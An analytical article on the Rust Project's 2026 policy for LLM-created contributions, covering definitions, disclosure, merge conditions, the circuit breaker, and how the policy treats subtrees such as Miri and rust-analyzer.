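The policy links to *What Colour are your bits?* (2004) as background, an essay about why programmers and lawyers misunderstand each other over copyright. The essay uses "Colour" for facts about where data came from, which nobody can discover by examining the data. In its example, the writer's friend "performed" John Cage's silent piece 4'33" as an MP3 by running other music through a software synthesiser at zero volume. Anyone could have made an identical file by compressing a string of zeroes, but the friend insisted, as an elaborate joke, that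 only the performed version was a recording of Cage's piece.

Lawyers distinguish between identical texts by their origin. In *What Colour are your bits?*, someone who pastes another person's four-word sentence without quotation marks is a plagiarist, but someone who happens to write the same sentence is an author. The essay also discusses Monolith, a program that scrambled copyrighted files with public ones on the theory that nobody could own the result. According to the essay, the copyright still applies because the result came from a copyrighted file. Likewise, under the origin rule, an LLM draft still counts as made by an LLM after someone edits it.

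The essay's example of a computer virus suggests a better defence of the rule. The owner of an infected computer treats every file from the old system as suspect, including the harmless ones, because the tools that would check each file can't be trusted. Similarly, reviewers want to know whether the author understands the code, but they can no longer judge that from a polished PR. Judging by the code's origin instead is cautious, though it will sometimes count against an author who understands every line.

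Code or text counts as LLM-created if an LLM wrote it, regardless of where the idea came from. In one sample disclosure in the Rust Project's guide for authors, an LLM points out an unused field and the contributor deletes it by hand, so the deletion isn't LLM-created. In another, an LLM works out why a web cache is failing and changes the configuration itself. That change is LLM-created, however well the contributor understands it.

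A contributor can remove the label only by discarding the text and starting again, which reviewers may ask for. According to the Rust Project's guide for reviewers, the rules for LLM-created code stop applying if the author redoes the PR without that code.

Earlier drafts of the policy used "originally authored". In the discussion of jyn514's proposal on 14 May, Cross suggested "generated" instead, quoting the commenter xtqqczze's point that a tool can't be an author. Two days later the draft used "originally created", which xtqqczze still disliked because it implied that LLM output could be creative. The final text keeps "created" but defines it as "generated", so the choice of word makes no practical difference.

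### Recording the origin

Nobody can reliably tell from code alone whether an LLM created it, so someone has to record that. The policy requires an `ai-assisted` label on LLM-created PRs. On 9 June, in the discussion of jyn514's proposal, walterhpearce objected that such labels exist only on GitHub and not in the code's version history. walterhpearce preferred a line in each commit, ideally naming the model, so that the project could trace and remove the code if a government later banned a model or someone found that its output was malicious.

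jyn514 thought removal unrealistic, because later changes build on earlier ones, and worried that outsiders would search a permanent record for people to harass. Another project member pointed out that many coding tools add no such line, and that some name the tool instead of the model. The same member noted that a disclosure in the PR description ends up in the merge commit automatically. That would preserve the origin outside GitHub, but the final policy doesn't say where in a PR the disclosure must go.

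### When is a change trivial?

A change is trivial if there is no other way to write it, or if the alternatives are nearly identical. The Rust Project's examples include typo fixes, Markdown links, replacing a word with a synonym, and type signatures for a trait implementation. A trait is a list of functions that a type must provide to implement it. The trait specifies each function's inputs and outputs, so everyone who implements it writes almost the same signatures.

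The exception covers documentation too, but the policy warns against PRs that contain only trivial changes, and the compiler team doesn't accept spelling fixes to its internal documentation from anyone.

Until mid-May, the draft defined "trivial" code changes, which it exempted, as those below the "threshold of originality", the minimum originality a work needs for copyright protection. This was an odd choice because the proposal's rules barred discussion of the copyright status of LLM output.

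On 16 May, in the discussion of jyn514's proposal, xtqqczze objected that the threshold of originality concerns an author's free and creative choices, so it can't meaningfully apply to an LLM. At first clarfonthey, who wanted stricter limits on LLMs than the draft contained, disagreed because they took the phrase to also mean that something was unique and substantial enough for copyright. But clarfonthey searched the other projects' policies that the proposal cited and found that none used the word "originality".

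xtqqczze then explained the consequence. If LLM output can never be copyrighted, all of it falls below the threshold, and all of it is trivial. An LLM could write an entire compiler optimisation and the exception would cover it as easily as a typo fix. clarfonthey called this "a compelling argument" and accepted a change of wording.

The draft's defenders replied, reasonably, that moderators knew what the rule meant and would decide the cases anyway. But contributors need to know whether their work counts as made by an LLM before they submit it. Cross complained in a related thread that the draft asked contributors to make "a quasi-legal determination" about their own work.

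The final test avoids the circularity because it compares possible versions of a change without considering who wrote it. Copyright law remains only as background reading. The policy links to an explanation of the threshold and mentions *Google v. Oracle*, the American case about copying API declarations. These are the lines that state how other programs can call a piece of code, and they are much like trait signatures.

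Length doesn't matter under this test. One commenter gave the example of the code that lets a program use a mutable reference to an iterator as an iterator, which is "a massive wall of text" but takes hardly any thought to write.

A very short change can be harder to classify. Suppose a compiler bug comes from a `<` that should be `<=`. Finding this may take days, and a wrong guess could make the compiler unsound. But once somebody knows the cause, there is only one sensible way to write the fix, so the change looks trivial. The test counts the ways to write a change and ignores this difficulty and risk. A reviewer who took the definition literally could let an LLM's one-character fix skip the experiment's safeguards.

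clarfonthey has proposed a different definition in RFC 3959, a request for comments in the Rust Project's repository for major proposals. There, LLM use is trivial if the LLM had no creative input into the decisions, and trivial use needs no disclosure. The proposal names accurate speech-to-text, basic completion of syntax, spell-checking and boilerplate code as examples. This deals better with the one-character fix, since an LLM that worked out the answer clearly contributed something. But a reviewer can't see who made the decisions, whereas the August test needs little more than the change itself.

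### Autocompletion

On 16 May, Cross pointed out that jyn514's draft didn't mention editors that use an LLM to complete code. These editors can now fill in whole functions and files, including safety comments, but people tend not to think of this as using an LLM. Cross proposed that work should count as LLM-created once the contributor accepts a non-trivial completion, and that only deleting the completion entirely could undo this. One project member replied that completions were usually too slight to matter. Another commenter had seen them produce whole tests of questionable quality.

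Because of the origin rule, the final policy applies equally to text from a chat window and text from an editor, but contributors still have to judge whether each completion is trivial. Completing the next word of a line is nearly always trivial. So is expanding the shorthand `foo().ret_some` into `if let Some(x) = foo() { return x }` in an editor, an example given in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*. A function generated from a five-word description usually isn't trivial, because another programmer could have written it quite differently.

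Other completions fall in between. After a programmer renames something or changes its type, GitHub Copilot may suggest matching edits nearby. Most of these are trivial if the first change left no real choice about the rest. One participant also described tools in which an LLM only ranks or filters suggestions that the editor produced without an LLM. The participant thought the policy would probably allow these tools because the LLM generates no code.

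The programmer with injured wrists, whose question started this exchange, usually knows exactly what to write before pressing Tab. But the programmer has also described a task in a comment and received an obscure command for the video tool ffmpeg on the next line. A contributor can therefore go from trivial to non-trivial use without changing tools or noticing much difference.

The policy requires disclosure even for trivial completions, though Nelson considers this probably excessive. The criticism is fair, because someone who relies on completions would have to disclose them in almost every PR, and reviewers would learn very little from it.

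### Speech-to-text

The policy doesn't mention dictation, though Nelson would allow it without disclosure. One participant in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* separated transcription from guesswork. By that participant's standard, if someone says "foo bar", the software may use context to choose between `foo_bar` and `FooBar`, but it may not substitute some other variable. The participant would also treat transcription differently from telling an LLM by voice to write code.

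Nelson's answer doesn't quite follow from the written rules. If the dictation software is an LLM, it generated the text, so the origin rule seems to apply. An accurate transcript is arguably trivial, since there is hardly any other way to write down the same words, but trivial changes require disclosure. The exception for trivial changes also fits dictated GitHub comments poorly, because the policy states it for the ban on LLM-created documentation but not for the ban on comments.

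A contributor who can't type comfortably therefore has to rely on a forum reply. RFC 3959 is stricter overall but better on this point, because it expressly permits accurate transcription on the ground that the speaker decided what to write.

### Reading a solution and then writing another

The permission to study an LLM's solutions privately and then write one from scratch also depends on the definition. When Cross argued for this permission in the discussion of jyn514's proposal on 14 May, clarfonthey first objected that it would override the policy's rules on rewording LLM output. Cross replied that there were no such rules, because rewording could never make LLM output acceptable. The permission covered only new text, which fell outside the definition.

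clarfonthey conceded that the reasoning had been slightly off, but stood by the objection. The reverse engineers whom clarfonthey cited, who refuse to read leaked source code, do clean-room work, which means reproducing what a piece of software does without ever seeing its code. By that standard, a contributor who has studied an LLM's solution can no longer write an independent one.

Cross answered, "Learning from things and writing one's own solution is not copying", and added that if it were, the project would have to worry about many other kinds of learning first. clarfonthey replied that copying wasn't the issue, arguing that people underestimate how much an LLM affects their work and that a general duty to disclose would avoid arguments about how much it had affected a particular PR. clarfonthey said that if a campaign filled the programming site Stack Overflow with subtly wrong answers,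 it would be reasonable to ask developers whether they had used the site.

Cross is more convincing about the definition. Clean-room programmers need to show that they copied nothing, so they avoid all contact with the original. The Rust policy doesn't try to prevent all influence, since it allows other private uses of LLMs. A clean-room standard would also make it pointless for a reviewer to ask for a rewrite, because the author has already seen the generated version.

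clarfonthey's argument for disclosure is harder to dismiss. A sentence about how the author arrived at a solution costs little and might warn a reviewer about a plausible mistake. RFC 3959 asks for such an explanation from contributors who learn from generated code without using it. But the duty would be difficult to limit when the reading took place long before the writing.

The policy also doesn't define "from scratch". Someone who retypes a generated function line by line and changes the variable names has plainly copied it, unlike someone who closes the window and writes a new function the next day, even if the two functions end up alike. For cases in between, the policy requires only that the result be in the contributor's "own style". Cross had suggested adding "(no copying)", which would have made the intention clearer, but the final text doesn't include it.

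### Mixed work

The definition covers an LLM draft that a person edits, but it is less clear whether it covers a person's draft that an LLM edits. The policy's summary says that people may use LLMs to "refine" their work, but if a contributor has an LLM polish a paragraph and posts the result, the LLM generated the posted words. Swapping in a synonym is trivial, and the Rust Project's guide for authors forbids having an LLM rewrite a disclosure. Neither rule settles how to treat an ordinary comment that an LLM has polished. The contributor would be safer asking the LLM for criticism and making the changes by hand.

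A PR can also mix human-written and LLM-generated code, as when a contributor writes 300 lines and accepts one generated helper function. The definition applies to text, while the `ai-assisted` label applies to a whole PR, and the policy doesn't set how much of a PR must be LLM-made for the label to apply.

For large renames, the guide recommends a syntax-rewriting tool such as ast-grep and lets an LLM write the tool's instructions. Neither the guide nor the policy explains whether the code the tool then produces is LLM-created. The policy tells contributors who are unsure about a case to ask the moderation team.

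## Under what conditions can LLM-created code be merged?

The teams accept LLM-created code only as an experiment meant to inform a later, permanent policy. Trivial changes need only disclosure. Under the Rust Project's policy, all other changes need disclosure and must be "pre-arranged, non-critical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed".

### The five conditions

A PR is pre-arranged if a reviewer has agreed beforehand to review LLM-created code. Newcomers must talk to the reviewer first, and the same reviewer must then take the PR. Authors may start writing before they have found a reviewer, but they may not open an ordinary PR until they find one. They may open a PR assigned to the placeholder account if they disclose the LLM's role, but the preferred option is to push the code to their own copy of the repository and post a link on Zulip, the project's chat service.

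This keeps LLM-created PRs out of the normal queue, so reviewers who dislike them don't have to read them. If one turns up there anyway, reviewers can close it with a standard message from the Rust Project's guide for reviewers. The condition also limits the size of the experiment, because the project can merge only as many LLM-created PRs as volunteers are willing to review. A newcomer may fail to find a reviewer even if the code is good.

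A non-critical PR is one that is extremely unlikely to make Rust unsound. The policy's examples of probably safe targets are all internal tools, such as tidy, which checks the repository's style rules, and linkchecker, which looks for broken links in the documentation. Probably unsafe targets include the trait system, the code that builds MIR, and the query system, which computes and stores the compiler's intermediate results.

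Most of the repository lies somewhere in between. The guide for reviewers suggests keeping LLM-created code out of the parts of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong". A mistake in linkchecker might cause a false alarm that somebody notices, but a mistake in the trait system might let an unsound program compile without warning. The guide also notes that much of rust-lang/rust, including the standard library, isn't part of the compiler. The library still calls for caution because it contains plenty of `unsafe` code. The boundary may become more precise, since Clippy's team expects to adopt whatever tooling rust-lang/rust chooses for marking critical areas.

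High-quality code is at least as good as other code in the repository. The teams don't want "vibe-coded" PRs, whose authors accept an LLM's output without much scrutiny, because many people besides the reviewer will have to read the code later. The Rust Project's guide tells PR authors to treat generated code as a draft and to make the smallest change that fixes the problem. It warns against unnecessary abstractions and against layers that keep the compiler's old internal interfaces working, since those interfaces aren't guaranteed to be stable.

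LLM-created code must meet a higher testing standard than human-written code, on the ground that LLMs make tests easier to write. The tests must cover every edge case that the author or reviewer can think of. If that part of the code has no test suite, the author must write one or close the PR, even if writing it is hard. But if an LLM's code is based on a wrong interpretation of the task, the tests it generates can check for the same wrong behavior. The guide for authors partly addresses this problem with instructions to check that a bug's test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, and to work out why the test triggers the bug.

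A PR is well-reviewed if the author and the reviewer both commit to fully understanding the code. Nobody can measure that directly, so the guide gives authors questions to ask themselves: what causes the bug, whether another fix would work and what its drawbacks would be, which behaviour stays the same and which test establishes that, and what they are still unsure about. The mentors would much rather help someone who admits uncertainty than work out later where a wrong guess came from.

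### One PR from first message to merge

Suppose a newcomer wants to use a coding agent to fix a hypothetical bug in which linkchecker misses broken links whose addresses contain an encoded space. The newcomer first searches for related issues and PRs. If an existing issue is labelled `E-easy`, the newcomer should not use an LLM under the guide for authors, because the project keeps those issues for people to practise on. If the label is `E-mentor`, the newcomer should ask first, since the mentor may not want to work with generated code.

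There is no such issue, so the newcomer writes to `#llm-mentoring`, a Zulip channel for finding reviewers. The first message should describe the newcomer's relevant experience and the problem they want to work on. It can also include an idea for the fix and a plan for testing it. This newcomer suspects that linkchecker compares addresses before decoding them, and proposes a test page with a broken link of the right kind. A reviewer who knows linkchecker volunteers.

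The newcomer starts the agent, which reads the Rust Project's *Agent instructions*. These forbid the agent from editing the repository for a PR until the user has named the reviewer; saying that somebody has agreed to review it isn't enough. The instructions are stricter here than the policy, which lets authors begin before finding a reviewer.

Next, the agent adds the test page and runs the test to confirm that it fails. It may not write the test and the fix in the same step. Before planning the fix, it must also decide whether the affected code is soundness-sensitive. Linkchecker only reads documentation pages, so the agent can write the fix and rerun the test to confirm that it passes. If the bug had been in the trait system, the agent would have had to leave the failing test in place, report the result and stop.

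The agent's instructions forbid it to write diagnostic messages, so if linkchecker needs a new error message, the newcomer should write it. The newcomer then rereads the whole change, not just the conversation with the agent, and removes any leftover debugging code. The guide also recommends asking a different model to look for faults. Before uploading the code, the agent asks the newcomer to confirm that they understand the change, have tested it, and have reviewed all of it since the last edit.

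The newcomer writes the PR description and the disclosure by hand. A good disclosure might explain that the newcomer found the bug and suggested the cause, and that the agent wrote the fix and the test. The description shouldn't list the standard compiler tests the newcomer ran, because the automatic system will run them anyway. The newcomer requests the agreed reviewer by writing `r?` and the reviewer's name.

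The reviewer must first add the `ai-assisted` label, and must also check that the PR doesn't contain LLM-written documentation, diagnostics or soundness-critical code. If the tests were missing, the reviewer could skim the PR and ask for them without reading the rest. Here the tests exist, but the reviewer wonders what happens when an address is encoded incorrectly. The newcomer has to explain this in their own words and add a test for it. Once both understand the change, the reviewer comments `@bors r+`, and bors tests and merges the PR as usual.

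For a fix of a few lines, meeting these conditions could easily take longer than writing the code by hand. That may be consistent with the policy's aims, since it recommends LLMs as a tool for writing "better, not faster".

### Who may submit critical code

Members of rust-lang, the project's GitHub organisation, don't have to meet the "non-critical" condition, but the other four conditions still apply to them. They and their reviewers are trusted to judge the risk, though the policy strongly discourages members from using the exemption because LLMs are very good at producing plausible code and soundness is hard to test. PRs written before the policy took effect are also exempt from the "non-critical" condition, whoever wrote them.

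The project has described the exemption for members in three different ways. Under the policy, membership is enough. In the August announcement, Nelson writes that the author must already be "a domain expert" and doesn't mention membership. The project's guide for reviewers requires them to close the PR unless its author is an organisation member with experience in the relevant area.

| Author of a critical LLM-created PR | Policy | Announcement | Guide for reviewers |
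|---|---|---|---|
| Member who is an expert on that part of the compiler | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Member who works on something unrelated | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Expert who isn't a member | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |

Nelson notes that the policy is the canonical text, so membership should decide a disputed case. But the guide's version is the most sensible, because someone who maintains a project website has no special ability to spot an unsound change to the trait system. A reviewer can enforce that version anyway by declining to volunteer. Experts outside the organisation have fewer options. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a contributor with more than 100 PRs over a decade called the new rules "extremely patronizing". That record would probably satisfy the announcement's wording, but not the policy's unless the contributor is also a member.

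People who read only the instructions for authors might not learn that the exemption exists. The Rust Project's guide tells every author to write soundness-critical code by hand. An agent that follows the repository's instructions will refuse to write such code for anyone, even an expert who insists and has a reviewer ready. Members can still use the exemption with a tool that doesn't read those instructions.

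The exemption is also in tension with the original proposal, in which jyn514 considered separate standards for project members and newcomers. Separate standards would have made moderation much easier and left more room for experiments, but they would also have reinforced existing power structures, widened the gap between authors and reviewers, and felt unfriendly to new people. The final policy accepts those drawbacks for critical code, where a newcomer's mistake could do the most damage.

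### The label and the git history

In the discussion of jyn514's proposal, Walter Pearce (walterhpearce) objected to the `ai-assisted` label partly out of concern for the experiment's data. Pearce wanted the project to be able to see which models people were using, what code each model had written, and where each did well or badly. With only a label, someone would have to filter the PRs and ask their authors.

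A machine-readable record in git, which stores every version of the code, would avoid that work. Other projects already keep one, often as a `Co-Authored-By` line that names the model.

Nelson feared harassment partly because moderation on GitHub is limited. Moderators can lock the discussion on a PR, but Nelson didn't think they could similarly control comments on commits. Deleting a record from a commit would also mean rewriting the history of the entire main branch. Nelson was somewhat more comfortable with having a bot copy the label into the PR description, and so into the merge commit, because that record would lead people back to the PR.

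Several participants liked the idea of using the merge commit. One project member thought it was most important to record whether a merge contained LLM-assisted code, and that the model's name was useful but secondary. Another commenter disliked `Co-Authored-By` because European law doesn't recognise an AI as an author, and because the line felt like an advertisement. Pearce accepted the merge commit as a compromise, and would also have accepted data from GitHub's interface, as long as a program could read it.

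The project has since done this only in part. One version of its pull request template warns authors that their description will become part of the merge commit, and shows them how to keep their disclosure out of the git history by putting markers around it. The version with two checkboxes puts the boxes between those markers, so the author's yes-or-no answer never reaches git, although the explanation below it normally would. Authors who fear harassment can therefore leave their disclosure out of the history, but this means nobody can rely on the history for a complete count of disclosures.

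The project also doesn't systematically record which model wrote what, and its agent instructions forbid agents to add a `Co-Authored-By` line. This is reasonable for reviewing a single PR, since the model's name doesn't show whether the author understands the code. But the experiment may run through several generations of models. If the PRs improve over a year, the project won't easily be able to tell whether the authors or the models got better.

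The public label already lets anyone look up LLM-created PRs and their authors, which also weakens Nelson's fear as an argument against a permanent record. A record in git would mainly make that information harder to remove.

Opinion elsewhere has not clearly moved in Pearce's direction. The Linux kernel project dropped its requirement for an AI tag in October, as Posch reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). Sean McArthur, who writes about Rust and open source, goes further in *AI disclosures provide no value* (seanmonstar, 2026), arguing that LLM output is easy enough to recognise and that a contributor's record of good work is a better reason for trust. McArthur is mostly criticising notices like "Generated with Claude", which Rust's guide also rejects. A sentence about who had the idea and who wrote the code gives a reviewer somewhat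 more information.

### How the circuit breaker works

The Rust Project's policy limits LLM-created merges to half of all merges in any six-week window, and calls this limit a circuit breaker. Once it trips, LLM-created merges pause until their share is back below 50%, and for at least ten days. According to the policy, LLMs might otherwise overwhelm the codebase, or contributors might find that they effectively had to use one. The six-week window matches the release cycle. The ten-day minimum matches the last stage of a final comment period and also prevents the rule from switching on and off every few hours.

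Some arithmetic shows how long a pause would last. Assume that merges are spread evenly over the 42 days of the window, and that people go on merging human-written PRs at the same rate during the pause. If an automatic check notices the breach as soon as the share passes 50%, the window contains almost equal numbers of both kinds. Each day of the pause then removes one day's worth of LLM-created merges from the window, while the human-written total stays the same. After *t* days, the LLM-created share is

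(42 − *t*) / (84 − *t*)

The share drops below half almost immediately, so the pause lasts the ten-day minimum. When the pause ends, the share is 32/74, or about 43%.

A late check makes the pause longer. Suppose nobody notices until the share has reached 60%, which means three LLM-created merges for every two human-written ones. The LLM-created total has to fall by a third before the two are equal. A third of the window is 14 days, so the pause lasts just over 14 days. In general, if *s* is the share when the pause begins, the share returns to 50% after

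42 × (2*s* − 1) / *s*

days. The ten-day minimum matters only when *s* is below about 57%. At 75%, the pause would last four weeks.

The policy strongly suggests automating the breaker, to avoid inconsistent enforcement and the resentment that would follow. Automation would also help because, if someone checked the figures late, contributors who submitted an LLM-created PR after that check would wait longer.

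The rule stops merges, but authors can still open PRs and reviewers can still read them. In the 50% example, ten days' worth of approved PRs could be waiting when the pause ends. If bors merged them all at once, the window would again contain 42 days' worth of LLM-created merges, which would put the share back at the limit and could trip the breaker again the same day. To avoid this, the project would have to release the backlog gradually. The policy doesn't mention this problem. The pause is meant for discussing how the experiment is going, whether contributors who avoid LLMs still feel included, and whether the rules should change.

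A pause seems unlikely as long as every LLM-created PR needs a volunteer. At the 2025 rate, contributors open about 1,200 PRs in six weeks. Even if the project merged only half of them, a pause would not begin until more than 300 of those merges were LLM-created, or about seven a day. The share could rise faster if regular contributors switched to LLM-created code, because their PRs would add to the LLM-created count and reduce the human-written count. The count also depends on honest disclosure, since a PR without the label counts as human-written.

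### What has the experiment shown so far?

By early December 2026, four months after the announcement, the project doesn't appear to have published any results, such as how many PRs had the `ai-assisted` label, how many of those it merged, or how many of their authors came back. There is also no public report that the circuit breaker has tripped. In *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, one participant told a critic that experiments were under way and that a survey of maintainers and recent contributors would follow, but gave no numbers.

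Nelson hopes to find out whether people are doing interesting and useful things with LLMs, whether they are learning, and whether they contribute again. The label should be enough to count repeat contributors, because anyone can use it to filter PRs on GitHub and see who opened them. The other two questions are matters of judgement.

For those judgements, the project relies on a private Zulip channel that all members of the rust-lang organisation can read. Every LLM-created PR is supposed to appear there. The channel is for collecting information and can't be used to approve or reject a PR. Members may discuss whether a PR meets the experiment's conditions and follows the rest of the policy. They must take technical and design questions to the PR or a public channel, and general arguments about the policy are off-topic.

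The private channel's rules also prohibit discussing a contributor's effort, communication style or intent. This protects people who can't see what members write about them, but it makes the channel less useful, because it would be hard to decide whether someone is learning without discussing how they answered the reviewer's questions or how much work they put in. Another drawback of the privacy is that contributors can read the rules but can't see members discuss how to apply them to the contributors' PRs.

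The policy sets no end date for the experiment, doesn't define success, and has no comparison group. Many newcomers never return after a first PR, whether or not they used an LLM, so a return rate for LLM users would mean little unless the project also measured the rate for newcomers who wrote their code by hand. Even that comparison would favour LLM users, because only they had to find a willing reviewer before opening a PR. Good results would support keeping the five conditions, but they wouldn't show that the project could safely drop any of them.

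## Does the policy cover submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies?

The policy excludes submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies, which are ways for rust-lang/rust to use code from other repositories. Those repositories can set their own LLM rules, and at least one allows much more than rust-lang/rust does. The policy also doesn't bind teams that haven't ratified it, such as the language team, even when they work inside rust-lang/rust.

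### How outside code gets in

Many of Rust's tools have their own repositories. Beránek and Jung (2026) explain in *How Josh helps Rust manage code across multiple repositories* that rust-lang/rust is large, its automated tests are slow, and its procedures mostly suit the compiler team. A team with its own repository can run faster tests and let a new maintainer merge changes to one tool without trusting that person with "all of Rust". But the tools also have to be in rust-lang/rust in some form, because its build system produces the copies that Rust programmers install.

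A submodule is a pointer to one commit, or saved version, of another repository. To move to a newer version of Cargo, a developer opens a PR that changes the pointer. Submodules are easy to set up, but nobody can change the compiler and the tool in the same PR. If a compiler change breaks the tool, developers have to merge the change, fix the tool in its own repository, and then open another PR to update the pointer. The tool may not work in the meantime.

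A subtree is a full copy of the other repository, including its history. Its files sit in rust-lang/rust like any others, so a developer can change the compiler and the tool together. But people edit both copies, so somebody has to keep them in sync. A "push" brings the tool's latest code into rust-lang/rust, and a "pull" takes edits made in rust-lang/rust back to the tool's own repository. The developers do this with a program called Josh, which is much faster than git's own subtree command. With git's command, a sync of Miri could run for hours without finishing.

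A crates.io dependency is a published package that Cargo downloads when somebody builds the compiler. The repository stores only its name and version.

The developers generally use crates.io for libraries that other people might want, subtrees for tools that rely on the compiler's internals, and submodules for tools that don't. *Using external repositories*, a chapter of the compiler developers' handbook, listed ten subtrees in June 2026. The Rust Project's submodule file had twelve entries at the end of August.

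| Mechanism | What rust-lang/rust stores | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Submodule | A pointer to one commit | Cargo; the project's copy of LLVM; the backtrace library; the Rust Reference and other books |
| Subtree | Files and history | Clippy; Miri, which runs Rust programs to find undefined behaviour; rust-analyzer, which provides code completion and navigation in editors; rustfmt, which formats code; the rustc-dev-guide |
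| crates.io dependency | A name and a version | rustc-rayon, a library for running work in parallel |

The rustc-dev-guide contains the project's advice on writing and reviewing LLM-created code, but the policy's ban on LLM-written documentation doesn't cover it because it is a subtree.

### Why the teams left it out

jyn514 gives several reasons in the proposal. The subtrees didn't have the same moderation problems as rust-lang/rust, so there was less hurry to write rules for them. Teams might also have good reasons to want different rules, since the standard for correctness is much higher in the compiler than in Clippy. And members had already spent more than a month trying to agree on a policy for the whole project, without significant progress. jyn514 thought it "nigh-impossible" to get everyone to agree and wanted to cut the project's losses.

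The argument about correctness is sound for Clippy, since a programmer can ignore a bad warning, but not for everything on the list. The miscompilation that the release team fixed in July came from LLVM. Two of the subtrees, stdarch and compiler-builtins, supply processor-specific functions and low-level arithmetic routines that end up inside compiled programs. A mistake in either could do as much damage as one in the parts of the compiler that the policy calls critical.

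The argument about moderation is stronger. A subtree's own team has already reviewed the code that arrives from it, so that code makes much less work for the compiler's reviewers than a stranger's PR does.

jyn514 also mentions a disadvantage of separate rules, which is that they make it harder to move a project into rust-lang/rust later. If a tool's team had accepted LLM-written documentation for years and then gave up its separate repository, the text would suddenly be in a place where the policy bans it. The policy has no rule for older text or code that moves in from elsewhere.

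### A sync that brings in LLM-created code

Suppose a contributor to rust-analyzer uses an LLM to write a feature, and rust-analyzer's maintainers merge it. A few weeks later, somebody pushes the code into a PR in rust-lang/rust. Nobody arranged for a reviewer beforehand, although the experiment requires it.

On 14 May, in the discussion of jyn514's proposal, Cross asked for a line that explicitly allowed syncs from repositories with other rules. Cross understood that the policy was meant to allow them but couldn't find this in the text. Nelson added one the same day. The final policy omits it and only lists submodules, subtrees and crates.io dependencies as out of scope.

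The experiment's conditions therefore don't apply to every push. If they did, rust-analyzer's maintainers would have to follow rust-lang/rust's rules in their own repository or stop syncing, so in practice they couldn't set their own policy. Submodules and dependencies are even simpler, because a PR that updates one usually changes a few lines of version information and doesn't contain the new code.

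Syncs also affect the circuit breaker. A push may contain dozens of changes, but it is a single PR, and since its code is out of scope, there is no reason to label it `ai-assisted`. The breaker would therefore count it as one human-written merge, even if an LLM wrote most of the code.

Because the policy excludes dependencies, a contributor could also try to evade it by having an LLM write a library, publishing it on crates.io, and then opening a short PR that adds it to the compiler. The policy doesn't address this directly. But a reviewer would still have to accept the new dependency, and the Rust Project's guide for authors tells contributors to think before adding one and to consult the project's guidance. A reviewer who noticed that the library was new and had no other users would have good reason to refuse.

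### A conflict that somebody resolves during a sync

If people have edited the same lines in both copies of a subtree, git can't combine the edits, and whoever runs the sync has to decide the result. Another participant replied to Cross that these decisions should follow the policy even if the tool's own repository doesn't. The participant didn't object to syncs in general, but thought they had too many nuances for a single footnote.

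The final text doesn't mention conflicts, and neither do the project's guides for authors and reviewers. The participant's distinction makes sense, because a conflict resolution is new code that the tool's maintainers may never have reviewed.

How much this matters depends on where the developer resolves the conflict. Miri's *Contribution Guide* tells developers whose push has conflicts to pull the compiler's changes into Miri and then push again. They resolve the conflict in Miri's repository, under Miri's rules, and the PR to rust-lang/rust should then merge cleanly. The question remains open for a developer who resolves the conflict in the rust-lang/rust PR itself or has to fix a test there that fails after the sync.

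Many conflicts also have only one sensible resolution, such as keeping both lines when two people each add one in the same place. Under the August policy, such a resolution would be a trivial change, which needs only disclosure.

### A PR that edits a subtree directly

The hardest case is a PR in rust-lang/rust that changes a subtree's files without a sync. According to the Rust Project's *Using external repositories*, contributors should normally send improvements for a tool to its own repository. But if a compiler change breaks a subtree, the author must fix it in the same PR. If a new tool feature needs compiler changes, the feature and those changes also belong in one PR.

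Suppose a contributor changes how a compiler function reports failure, and rust-analyzer uses that function. The contributor writes the compiler change by hand and has an LLM rewrite the affected part of rust-analyzer. The policy clearly covers the compiler change and the PR description, so the contributor has to write the description personally. It is less clear which rules apply to the rust-analyzer change.

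One could argue that the exclusion applies to a subtree's files even when they are changed in rust-lang/rust. The policy excludes "subtrees" without qualification, and the LLM's code will end up in rust-analyzer's repository after the next pull. On this reading, rust-analyzer's rules apply, and the contributor doesn't need to find a willing reviewer first.

One could also argue that a PR in rust-lang/rust is a contribution to rust-lang/rust, whichever files it changes. A reviewer from the ratifying teams may have to read the code, and under the policy, reviewers don't have to read LLM output unless they choose to. This reading fits the policy's purpose better and avoids splitting one PR between two sets of rules, which would be awkward because the `ai-assisted` label applies to the whole PR. Still, the text doesn't rule out the first reading, so the contributor should ask the moderators or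 follow both sets of rules.

Pulls can cause the opposite problem. The August policy's exception for trivial changes presumably applies inside a subtree's directory too, but Miri's rules have no such exception. If someone used an LLM to fix a typo in rust-lang/rust's copy of Miri, the next pull would carry the fix into Miri's own repository, where the same person could not have submitted it. A typo fix is unlikely to bother anyone, but a larger edit could get into Miri the same way without any Miri maintainer having agreed to it.

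### The other repositories' own rules

Clippy follows the August policy, although jyn514 had used Clippy as the example of a project that might need different rules. Future amendments will apply to Clippy automatically, even though its team has no vote on them. Its contributors have to read "diagnostics" to mean Clippy's user-facing output in general, which matters because Clippy mainly produces warnings.

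Miri's rules are much shorter. Contributors can use LLMs privately, but they can't submit LLM-generated code, documentation or text, with a few exceptions. They can post machine translations, preferably from a dedicated translation tool because a general-purpose LLM is more likely to alter the meaning. An issue may include a clearly separated LLM-generated section if the rest makes sense without it. Contributors may submit LLM-generated code if a Miri maintainer has already agreed to mentor them and will review it. The PR has to name that maintainer.

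This resembles the experiment in rust-lang/rust, but without the list of critical areas, the special testing standard or the circuit breaker. The wording is very close to that of a simpler policy Matsakis sketched for rust-lang/rust in mid-May, after finding the draft "bewildering and hard to follow". Miri has far fewer contributors than the compiler, so it can probably leave more to its maintainers' judgement.

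The most permissive rules are in rust-analyzer's *AI POLICY*. Contributors may use LLMs to write code without finding a reviewer first, and the maintainers "kindly ask" them to disclose it. Contributors must describe issues and explain PRs in their own words, and they can't let an autonomous agent open either. They can't use an LLM to write code for beginner issues that come with instructions. The maintainers could often fix such a bug faster than they can explain it, and they write the instructions only so that a newcomer can learn.

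rust-analyzer has an unusual rule for the code that works out what a Rust program means, for example by inferring types or expanding macros. Contributors who use an LLM here, even just to analyse a bug, have to cite the part of the compiler that their change follows, and explain the connection if it isn't obvious. rust-analyzer has to agree with the compiler, so a plausible guess is not good enough. In this area rust-lang/rust relies on a ban for most contributors, while rust-analyzer asks for evidence that a reviewer can check. The compiler's developers couldn't copy the rule directly, because they have no second compiler to cite.

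Because a subtree includes all of a repository's files, rust-lang/rust now also contains rust-analyzer's policy. A contributor who finds that file could easily mistake it for the compiler's policy.

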